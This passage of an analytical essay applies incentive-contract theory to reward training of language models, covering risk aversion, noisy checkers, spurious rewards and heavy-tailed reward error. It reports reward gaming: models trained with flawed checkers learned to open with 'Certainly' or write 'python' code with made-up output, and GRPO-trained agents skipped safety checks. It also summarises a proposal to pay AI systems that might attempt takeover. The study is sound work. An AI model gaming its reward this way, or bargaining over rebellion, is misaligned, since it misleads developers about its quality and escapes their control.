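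This reason for weak incentives also requires that the agent be free to refuse. Employers pay workers a premium for bearing risk only because the workers would otherwise go elsewhere. An employer of conscripts could expose them to any amount of risk without raising their pay, because they couldn't leave.

Finally, the principal must be better able to bear the risk. Suppose ε is luck in the output itself, so that someone has to bear it, and the principal has a risk aversion of r_P. Repeating the derivation gives a best rate of (1 + r_Pσ²c″)/(1 + (r + r_P)σ²c″). With r = r_P = 2 and the other numbers as before, the rate is 3/5 instead of 1/3. A principal who is much more risk-averse than the agent should set a rate close to 1, which leaves the agent with nearly all the risk. Shareholders who own small parts of many companies can bear risk easily, but the owner of one small workshop may not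 be able to.

The formula can hold even without risk aversion. Holmström and Milgrom point out that if an agent can inflate the measure at some cost, the waste can lead to the same best rate. Suppose inflating the measure by m costs the agent m²/4. A risk-neutral agent chooses m = 2α and wastes α², which equals the earlier risk premium for r = 2 and σ² = 1, so the best rate is again 1/3. A weak incentive therefore doesn't show that a worker is risk-averse, and weak incentives may still be best for a model that isn't.

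### Why ordinary training has no risk premium

The usual training objective, E[R] − (1/k) KL(π‖π₀), depends on the scores only through their average. Suppose one answer always scores 1, and another scores 0 or 2 with equal probability. The objective treats them as equally good, which means that r, the economist's coefficient of risk aversion, is zero.

No one has to compensate the model for variable scores either, since it receives no wage and can't refuse the training. The model also carries no risk for the developer. When an employer pays a fixed wage, bad luck reduces the employer's profit instead of the worker's income. When a good answer gets a low score by accident, there is no lost income for the developer and the model to share.

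Under the ideal policy π_k, the training objective equals (1/k) log Z(k), where Z(k) is the average of e^(kR) over answers from the base policy. The worker's certainty equivalent, −(1/r) log E[e^(−rw)], is the same expression with r in place of −k. A positive k therefore corresponds to a negative r, so in this respect the objective resembles the preferences of someone who enjoys risk rather than someone averse to it. For small k, its value is roughly the base policy's average score *plus* ½k times the variance of its scores.

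The variance helps because it comes from differences between answers, and training can move probability towards the answers that score much better. The seamstress, by contrast, can't choose to have only the days with good cloth. Random variation in the score of a single answer doesn't raise the value of the ideal policy in this way.

### Risk attitudes that a designer chooses

A developer can build risk aversion into training deliberately. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *TAP* for models that use software tools on a person's behalf. A user might ask such a model to free up disk space, and the model might delete files that the user still needs. Checking first slightly lowers the reward every time but prevents a rare disaster, much like buying insurance. In their tests, attempts that skipped the check earned more on average, so training on the average reward taught the models to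 skip it.

TAP replaces the average reward with its certainty equivalent, using the same exponential utility function as the linear contract, with r = 2. Before applying it, TAP standardises the scores within each group of attempts. If nine of ten attempts succeed equally well and one ends in disaster, GRPO gives the disaster a signal of −3 and each success +0.33, while TAP gives them about −8.9 and +0.99. In a group that splits evenly between two scores, both methods give signals of about +1 and −1. Relative to an evenly split group, the group with a disaster therefore counts roughly three times as much under TAP as under GRPO.

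Dong and colleagues measured how often models caused harm when a hidden hazard was present. On CAPE-Bench, a set of paired tasks that differ in one hidden fact, GRPO raised the harm rate of the open model Qwen3-8B from 31% to 86%, and TAP reduced it to zero. For OLMo-3-7B the rate was 34% before training, 86% after GRPO and 28% after TAP. TAP helped less on SafeTask, Dong and colleagues' own benchmark, where TAP-trained Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B still caused harm in 67% and 82% of hazardous episodes. Multiplying the penalties by four or eight under GRPO didn't make the models check more often, since normalisation largely cancels such increases.

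This training does reflect risk aversion, but it is the user's, who would rather accept small, regular losses than lose important files. The developer chooses r to suit that user and doesn't pay the model a risk premium. The incentive also doesn't weaken overall, because the worst attempts now affect the model more.

Another option is to apply a concave function to the scores, so that each extra point counts for less, and then train on the average as usual. This penalises risky answers when the same answer can receive different scores. If a given answer always gets the same score, there is no risk to penalise, and the function only changes the gaps between scores.

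Those gaps can matter a great deal. In the router example, brief, complete and padded answers score 0, 1 and 2, but only the complete ones help readers. With these scores, the best choice of k makes half of the answers complete. Replacing each score R with 1 − e^(−R) changes the scores to 0, 0.63 and 0.86, so padded answers score only slightly higher than complete ones. The best k then makes 68% of the answers complete. This helps because it weakens the reward for padding, where the score is misleading. If the score were misleading at the low end instead, the same function could make training worse.

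### A developer who may have the wrong score

Dong and colleagues assume the reward is correct and worry about rare bad outcomes. A developer may also worry that the reward itself is wrong, and can justify a weaker incentive on that basis with a calculation much like the employer's.

Suppose that training with reward strength k changes the true quality of a model's answers by gk − ½k², where g is the initial improvement in quality per unit of reward strength and ½k² is the growing harm from pushing the model too far. The developer doesn't know g, but believes it is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance s². A developer who cares only about the average result chooses k = 1. A developer with risk aversion ρ subtracts ½ρs²k² from the average and chooses k = 1/(1 + ρs²), which is 1/3 if ρ = 2 and s² = 1.

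The fraction is the same as before, but the reasoning differs. In the contract, a principal who dislikes risk in the output wants a higher commission, because that passes the risk to the worker. A developer can't pass the risk of a bad score to the model, and can reduce it only by training less hard on the score or learning more about whether the score is right. More samples of the same score won't show whether it is right, since an error in what the score rewards is present in all of them. The developer would need other evidence, such as reports from people who used the model's answers on whether they worked.

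The strength of this argument depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A company testing a small model that it can easily retrain may reasonably behave as if ρ were close to zero, while one training a model for hospitals probably shouldn't. Even a developer with ρ = 0 should lower k if the evidence suggests that g is smaller on average, because that changes the expected result, which matters regardless of risk aversion.

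### Paying a deployed model

The argument might still apply after training, if a deployed model wanted money and could turn work down. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue that it is plausible and useful to model AI agents as maximising what the user pays minus the cost of doing the task. They propose paying AI services by results. In one experiment they describe, a user wants a service to send each task to its best language model, although the service would save money by using cheaper ones. Under the best contract, the user pays three cents for a long answer without checking it, but checks short answers against a stronger model's work and pays 47 cents for the good ones. The user does 14% better than under the best simpler contract they compared.

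They acknowledge that their assumption partly conflates AI agents with the companies that provide them. The distinction matters because the company receives the money and can refuse a contract. It may also dislike risk, though a provider with thousands of customers can average out most of the luck in individual tasks. Contract theory may describe such a company quite well. Their evidence that the agents themselves pursue money is weaker. They cite a decline in the coding tool Claude Code's performance on complex tasks after its designers let the model decide how long to think and lowered the default effort. Those changes saved the provider money, but they don't show that the model was pursuing it.

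A user who promises a model a tip is offering money that the model usually cannot receive or spend. If the promise changes the answer, the model could have learned to respond differently to those words without having any interest in money.

Some researchers propose paying AI systems directly. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers future systems whose goals conflict with their developers' and which might try to escape human control. If such a system were neutral about risk and thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe's resources would persuade it to cooperate. The proposal is to train systems to be averse to risk in money and computing power, so that they prefer a small but likely payment to a gamble on taking over.

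If a system's risk aversion r is 0.01 per dollar, and it expects a 50% chance of successful rebellion and a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, it would cooperate for about $394. That is roughly ten cents a day when spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year. If r is one millionth per dollar, the sum is about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be less than the system's work is worth. Too much risk aversion is dangerous, since the system might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to a less certain payment of $394. The scheme also fails if a system is more confident of winning a rebellion than of getting paid.

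Risk aversion makes a worker more expensive to motivate, but in Forethought's proposal it makes an AI system cheaper to persuade, because the risk lies in rebelling. If the system's payment did depend on measured performance, the extra pay needed to compensate it for risk would be tiny. A system with r = 0.01 would need an extra two-hundredth of a cent a day if its daily pay had a standard deviation of ten cents.

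Most current models don't seem to have even that much aversion to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens on average and GPT-5.1 at 9.29. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which counts as neutral because the sure offers came in whole tokens. Newer models more often calculate the expected value. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, was more averse to risk, and its answers depended more on context. Opus 5.5 was more averse still and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

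Developers can change these attitudes, though not very precisely. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character with r = 0.01 per dollar and trained four open models to behave like it. They then tested the models on questions in a different form, for instance with words like "likely" in place of numerical odds. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original kind of question. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down every gamble that was only slightly better than the sure payment. All four models also developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards.

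## Random error in the measure of performance

Noise lowers an employer's best commission rate only if the worker is risk-averse. Holmström explains that if the worker is risk-neutral (r = 0), the employer can get the best possible effort despite the noise by renting the job to the worker for a fixed fee.

Ordinary reward training also has an r of zero, so noise gives a developer no reason of this kind to weaken the reward. Noise can still do harm through the updates, and how much depends largely on whether the same error would recur if the developer scored the same answer again.

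### Fresh noise and persistent error

Suppose people grade a model's answers out of ten. A tired grader might give a good answer 6 instead of 7, and another grader might give it 8. This is fresh noise, which changes every time someone scores the answer. A program that compares answers with a key might mark 0.5 wrong because the key has 1/2. This is persistent error, which affects a particular answer or type of answer in the same way each time. Averaging many scores reduces fresh noise but not persistent error.

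A fixed program gives the same verdict each time it checks the same answer, so its errors are persistent. Its errors also tend to occur together on answers to the same question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of them, an audit of eight answers per question, the checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within a question. Independent errors would have a correlation of zero, though part of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of some questions.

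Training a reward model on human grades can also turn the fresh noise in each grade into persistent error, because the model repeats whatever mistakes it learned from the grades. Collecting more grades would reduce this error but cost more money.

### What fresh noise costs

Let the observed score be R + ε, where ε averages zero for every answer. The training program estimates the gradient by multiplying each score by ∇log π(y), the direction in which changing the parameters makes answer y more likely. The noise adds ε∇log π(y) to the estimate. Because ε averages zero for every answer, this term also averages zero, and the expected gradient is the same as it would be without noise. The ideal policy for any given k is also unchanged.

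Noise makes each estimate less precise. Suppose the model answers 17 times 24 correctly one time in five, and training can change only the odds of a right answer. Suppose also that the program measures scores relative to their average, and that each score gets its own random error with a standard deviation of 1, which equals the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers. The variance of the estimate is then nearly four times as large, so the developer needs nearly four times as many answers to get an equally good estimate. Smaller steps also reduce the effect of the noise, but training then needs more of them to reach the same k.

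Random error that is independent from one score to the next makes training take more compute, but it isn't a reason to weaken the reward. Training adds up thousands of small updates, so lucky and unlucky scores largely cancel, whereas a worker has to live on the pay she gets.

### Checkers that can err in only one direction

When scores are 0 or 1, errors can't average zero for every answer, because an error can only lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Suppose a checker rejects correct answers at the false-negative rate and accepts wrong ones at the false-positive rate, and errs at random otherwise. The gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

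J = 1 − (false-negative rate) − (false-positive rate)

Statisticians call J Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict the direction of training. On average, the updates favour correct answers if J is positive and wrong answers if it is negative. If J is zero, they favour neither.

In the ideal policy, this noise has the same effect as replacing k with Jk. Suppose the base model is right 20% of the time and k = 3. Training with a perfect checker raises accuracy to 83%. If the checker makes each type of error 20% of the time, J is 0.6 and accuracy rises only to 60%. The developer can restore the 83% by raising k from 3 to 5. Noise is therefore a reason to strengthen the reward here, which is the opposite of the economists' advice.

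GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within each group, so noise that makes the scores more variable, even zero-mean noise, shrinks the normalised gap between correct and wrong answers. With a perfect checker and the same 20% accuracy, that gap is 2.5. The noisy checker reduces it to about 1.3, because it shrinks the raw gap to 0.6 and also increases the standard deviation. If every answer in a group is wrong, a perfect checker produces no update, but a noisy one makes the scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those accidental differences into a full-sized update in a random direction.

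Rad and colleagues analysed an idealised version of GRPO without a KL penalty and found that any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy, though noise affects how long this takes. Late in training, doubling the number of steps cuts the share of wrong answers to a quarter if the checker is perfect, but only to a half if it gives some false negatives. Real training has a limited number of steps, and often a KL penalty as well, so noise that slows learning can also leave the final model less accurate.

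### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs, with random errors in the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J, so the effect of the errors depended on more than J.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They made the checker accept wrong answers or reject correct ones at random, at rates of 20% and 50%. The errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy in most runs. But Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo's final accuracy was lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

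Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for whole questions, so that every wrong answer to an affected question earned a point and every correct one earned nothing. Qwen2.5-7B still learned almost as much as with correct rewards when 40% of the questions were reversed. The error on each affected question was persistent, but the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so what it learned from the other 60% probably outweighed what it learned from the reversed ones. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicted slow learning at worst.

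| Model and task | Error in the reward | Score with correct rewards | Score with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions reversed | 75.85% | 72.02% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 30% of questions reversed | | Collapsed |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, programming | J = 0.3, mostly false negatives | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, programming | J = 0.3, mostly false positives | 20.8% | 14.6% |

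Other results in the survey vary just as widely. In one set of experiments, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, so some loss is expected even from the ideal policy. They also left out clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one batch of answers can change the policy. Restoring it recovered about six points in a short test.

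Training does tolerate noise, but most of the evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

### Random rewards that seemed to work

If rewards are pure chance, J is zero and training shouldn't improve anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each of a model's answers a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and still gained 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers produced a gain of 29.1 points, and rewarding a particular wrong answer to each question produced a gain of 24.1.

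Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly improved little or got worse when trained on random or incorrect rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training without correct answers helped much less on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Those problems were written after the model's training data ended.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping. GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move from its value when the program sampled the answers, typically to within 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts with a probability of 0.85, for which the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Under random rewards, clipping leaves an average push upward when the probability falls below 0.68. The matching push downward would begin above 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Tokens that were already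 likely therefore tend to become more likely. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two pushes roughly balance.

Strengthening a model's habits helps if those habits are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on random or other uninformative rewards, the model wrote code in around 90% or more of its answers. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, though some runs improved by chance.

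Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a newer set. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance.

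The explanation remains disputed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that such rewards help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and reported improvements in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

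None of these explanations requires the random scores to contain information about which answers are right. A gain on an old benchmark therefore doesn't show that a noisy reward was good enough, unless the same model gains clearly less when trained on random rewards.

### Persistent error that is unrelated to quality

Persistent error doesn't average out, and training can select for it. Suppose the score is R = V + X, where V is an answer's true quality and X is a persistent error. Assume that, among the base policy's answers, V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances s² and σ².

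The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(kR), which equals e^(kV) times e^(kX), so it changes the distributions of true quality and error separately. Multiplying a normal distribution of variance v by e^(kz) raises its mean by kv and leaves its variance unchanged. Mean true quality therefore rises by ks², the mean error by kσ², and the mean score by k(s² + σ²). The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance v is the squared distance between their means divided by 2v. The total for quality and error is therefore k²(s² + σ²)/2.

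With a KL divergence of 2 and s² = 1, the results are as follows.

| Error variance, σ² | Reward strength, k | Rise in score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 4.47 | 0.89 |

The noisiest measure produces the largest rise in the score and the smallest rise in quality. Only a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the rise in the score reflects better quality, for the same reason that a student who comes top in one exam usually does a little worse in the next. A developer who watches only the score will greatly overestimate the improvement in quality.

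But here too, noise alone gives no reason to stop training early. The covariance between quality and score stays at s² however large k becomes, so each increase in k still improves quality.

Random error justifies weaker incentives if moving away from the base policy is itself harmful, for instance because it damages skills that the score doesn't cover. Suppose each unit of KL divergence lowers quality by one unit. The net gain is then ks² − k²(s² + σ²)/2, which is largest when k = 1/(1 + σ²/s²). With s² = 1, raising the error variance σ² from 0 to 1 cuts the best k from 1 to ½.

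This is the employer's formula with r = 1 and c″ = 1/s², although the calculation involves no risk aversion. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar case in a footnote, where they replace the risk premium with the resources an agent wastes on inflating the measure. In training, the waste is the part of the KL divergence that goes into raising the error, which is k²σ²/2.

How much this matters depends on how harmful the movement is, and in some runs it may be very harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.2-3B, trained with a noisy checker and no correction, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. The KL divergence measures such damage only roughly, so a developer who wants to know its extent has to test the other skills directly.

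### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the reassuring result can fail when such errors are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. By the theorem, if scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the base policy, some policy has an average score above the target and stays within the limit.

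For example, suppose a score above t has probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. Moving 0.1% of a policy's probability onto answers that score over 10,000 adds more than 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Moving 0.001% onto answers that score over a million also adds more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average by at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

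Nearly all of this policy's answers still come from the base policy. If the error causes the heavy tail and true quality has a light tail, the score rises sharply while average quality stays close to where it began.

Reducing k doesn't solve the problem, because for a heavy-tailed score, Z(k), the average of e^(kR) under the base policy, is infinite for every positive k. The training objective then has no maximum, and the formula for the ideal policy is undefined. Capping the score, as an employer might cap a bonus, works better. Scores of 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails, so the theorem concerns open-ended scores such as those from reward models. A cap discards real differences in quality if true quality is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would learn to ignore the difference between large gains and huge ones.

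But they also proved that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than it states. An error whose tail falls like e^(−x) counts as light-tailed, but it makes Z(k) infinite once k reaches 1. This doesn't happen when the tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

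Training may not find the bad policies, even though they exist. Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which might still improve quality. They were more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence fixed, where the model can raise its score further only by making rare errors larger or by giving up quality.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. The scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 but produced a KL divergence of 13. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models could behave differently. A model with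 a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum, but Kwa and colleagues argue that scores can still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Earlier experiments by others had shown that true quality can fall as a model trains harder on a reward model's scores. If the tails are light, errors that are independent of quality can't explain this. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the errors probably depend on quality, so that answers whose scores are too high tend to be worse in other respects.

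Assuming that the error is independent of quality is demanding, because an error can average zero at every level of quality and still depend on quality. In one counterexample, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score of an answer within one standard deviation of the average has a normal error with variance 4, and every other answer's score is exact. The highest scores belong almost entirely to answers of near-average quality, because only those can have large errors. If a developer keeps only answers above some score, their average quality falls back to zero as the threshold rises. KL-regularised training does better, but average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

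Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding them to a correct checker. False negatives did little lasting harm. When the checker rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic.

False positives were worse. One checker accepted answers that were close to the right number. By about step 50 it accepted almost everything the models wrote, which left them almost nothing to learn from, and their true accuracy stopped improving. Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to begin their answers with it and continued to reason mostly correctly, but final accuracy was 64.3% instead of 85.6%. When the accepted word was "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

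The average error rate at the start poorly predicted these outcomes, since the "python" error was rare at first. Gupta and Joshi explain that the damage depended on how often the model already used the word and how much more reward it earned by using it. A version of the error that occurred only half the time didn't spread.

Other persistent errors do limited harm because the model can't easily exploit them. In one experiment in the survey, programming tests that missed some bugs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. In another, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. The average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

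The "python" result is more extreme than it would have been under the ideal policy. That checker accepted every correct answer, and the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so accuracy on a given question could only rise. If a model starts with 30% correct answers and 1% "python" answers, the ratio between them stays at 30 to 1, and accuracy approaches 97%. On a harder question, with 0.1% correct answers and 1% "python" answers, the "python" answers remain 10 times as common as the correct ones. In a real network, an update that makes "python" more likely on hard questions also makes it more likely on easy ones, which is probably why the models lost arithmetic they could already do.

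## Several tasks, of which only some are measured

Employers face a version of the "python" problem when a job has several parts and they can measure only some of them. The main example in Holmström and Milgrom is teaching. Tests measure pupils' basic skills fairly well, but are much worse at measuring their curiosity, creative thinking and ability to express themselves. Critics of performance pay argue that teachers whose pay depends on test results will neglect whatever the tests leave out.

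Holmström describes an investigation in Atlanta that found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 competency test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. He thinks the harm from ordinary teaching to the test, which breaks no rules, is the larger issue.

### A model with two tasks

Let t₁ be the effort a teacher puts into basic skills and t₂ the effort she puts into higher-order thinking. The test measures t₁ with some random error, and nothing measures t₂. Her cost of effort, C(t₁, t₂), depends on both. The school values an extra unit of t₁ at B₁ and an extra unit of t₂ at B₂. Equation (7) in Holmström and Milgrom's article gives the best commission rate on test results:

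α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as she does more of it, like c″ in the one-task model. C₁₂ is how much harder a unit of one task makes the next unit of the other. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive, since they compete for her time and energy, and complements if it is negative, since doing one makes the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definitions and compares these links between tasks to those between different aspects of an AI model's output.

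Risk aversion, r, appears only in the denominator. For a risk-neutral teacher, r = 0 and the formula becomes

α = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂

The teacher adds to t₁ until the last unit costs her α. She earns nothing for t₂, so she adds to it only until its marginal cost is zero. One more unit of t₁ raises the marginal cost of t₂ by C₁₂, so she cuts t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring that cost back to zero. The school gains B₁ from the extra t₁ and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ from the cut in t₂. The extra unit of t₁ costs the teacher α, which the school ultimately pays for, so the school should raise α until it equals the net gain, B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

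Suppose the cost function is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ct₁t₂ − t₂, and B₁ = 1. The final term means that the teacher enjoys teaching higher-order thinking up to a point, and would do one unit of it unpaid if she did nothing else. Since C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = c, the best rate is 1 − cB₂.

| c | B₂ | Best α | Effort on basic skills, t₁ | Effort on thinking, t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
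| 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

When the tasks compete, the best rate is below the full value of basic skills, and it falls further as thinking becomes more valuable. With c = 0.25 and B₂ = 2, the surplus is 2.40 at the full rate of 1, 2.50 with a fixed wage, and 2.53 at the best rate, 0.5.

The advice reverses when the tasks are complements. If pupils who read fluently are easier to draw into a discussion, the school should pay more for test results than basic skills are worth to it, because the payment also encourages some of the teaching that the school can't measure.

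The simplified formula applies only while the teacher does some of both tasks. With c = 0.25, she does no work on basic skills at any rate up to 0.25. If B₂ is 3 or more, the school can't do better than a fixed wage. If a teacher would do a lot of test preparation unpaid and the school wants less of it, the formula can give a negative rate. A negative rate would mean charging her for good results, which she could avoid by letting the results get worse. As Holmström and Milgrom point out, the best rate may then be zero even if the test is perfectly accurate.

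A school with risk-averse teachers has two separate reasons for weak incentives. In the formula for the rate, competition between the tasks reduces the numerator and risk increases the denominator. With c = 0.25, B₂ = 1 and rσ² = 1, the two together lower the rate to 0.39. If the teachers were not risk-averse, the rate would be 0.75, which is still below 1. The multitask argument may therefore still hold for a model in training, even though the argument from risk fails.

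### The contractor on a fixed wage

Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 1 covers an extreme case. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house and can see whether he finishes on time (speed), but can't measure his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice (care). The contractor finds an hour spent on either equally taxing, and is content to work a certain number of hours without extra pay. The homeowner values both, but a job done without care is worth nothing, however quickly it is finished. The best linear contract then pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

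The proof compares a fixed wage with a bonus and a penalty. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he divides them as the homeowner asks. If the contract pays any bonus for speed, only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra, so he spends all his time on speed and the job is worthless. If the contract penalises speed, he spends all his time on care, which can't be better than the division the homeowner would have chosen. So neither a bonus nor a penalty is better than the fixed wage. If he is also risk-averse, the bonus costs the homeowner even more.

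Suppose he will happily work eight hours a day, and the value of a day's work is the hours he spends on care multiplied by one more than the hours he spends on speed. The best division is 4.5 hours on care and 3.5 on speed, which gives a value of 20.25. A penalty for speed makes him spend all eight hours on care, which reduces the value to 8. If speed earns a bonus of even one cent, he spends no time on care and the value is zero.

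This helps explain some of the puzzles that Holmström and Milgrom began with. Commercial buildings are more standardised than home improvements, so the buyer can specify and monitor quality, which makes it safe to reward the builder for finishing on time. A restaurant manager affects both today's sales and the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A franchisee owns much of that value and will look after it despite a strong incentive to increase sales. A large commission on sales might lead a salaried manager, who doesn't own that value, to neglect it.

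The one-cent result holds only if the contractor is exactly indifferent between speed and care without a bonus. A contractor with even a little pride in his work would ignore a cent, and a small bonus might then do some good. The teacher's commission, which falls gradually as competition between her tasks increases, is probably a better guide to most jobs.

### What the argument assumes about the agent

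Unmeasured tasks are a reason for weak incentives only if they compete with the measured ones. When they don't (c = 0 in the teacher's example), the best rate is the full 1, no matter how much the school values higher-order thinking.

The unmeasured task also has to matter enough for a fixed wage to be best. In Proposition 1, the job is worthless without it. If a quick but careless job were worth 30 to the homeowner, more than the 20.25 from a balanced one, a small bonus for speed would be better than the fixed wage.

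Finally, the agent must do some of the unmeasured task unpaid, because a reward can't draw effort away from something the agent wasn't going to do. If we remove the −t₂ term from the teacher's cost and keep c = 0.25, she never teaches higher-order thinking. The school then has no such teaching to protect, so the best rate goes back up to 1. Holmström and Milgrom assume that such unpaid effort exists, and observe that this doesn't affect the best contract in one-task models but can matter a great deal when there are several tasks.

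Holmström explains that an employer can encourage unmeasured work either by weakening the reward for the measured task or by also paying for some measure of the neglected one, even a poor measure. If the tasks are perfect substitutes and both are needed, the two rates must be equal, or the worker will do only the better-paid task. If the worker is also risk-averse, a very noisy measure of the neglected task keeps the rate for that task low, and therefore the rate for the other task too.

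A developer has more to gain from such a measure. With enough samples, even a very noisy score for the neglected quality can support a full-strength reward if it is unbiased.

### From competing tasks to competing answers

A language model doesn't get tired, and the ideal policy π_k has no stock of effort to divide among tasks. It divides probability among answers, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. An unmeasured quality declines if the answers that gain probability have less of it than the answers that lose it.

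Let Q be the unmeasured quality of an answer, and let V = B₁R + B₂Q be the answer's total value. The covariance identity implies that each extra point of average score changes average Q by Cov(Q, R)/Var(R), the slope of the regression line of Q on R. In the teacher's contract, the corresponding ratio is −C₁₂/C₂₂, the change in t₂ for each extra unit of t₁.

In one case the formulas match exactly. Assume, as in the earlier example of random error, that each unit of KL divergence lowers quality by one unit, and that R and Q are jointly normal under the base policy. The average of V then rises by k Cov(V, R), and the damage is ½k²Var(R). The best reward strength is

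k = B₁ + B₂Cov(Q, R)/Var(R)

With B₁ = B₂ = 1, a slope of −0.25 gives k = 0.75 and a slope of 0.25 gives k = 1.25, the same as the teacher's commission rates.

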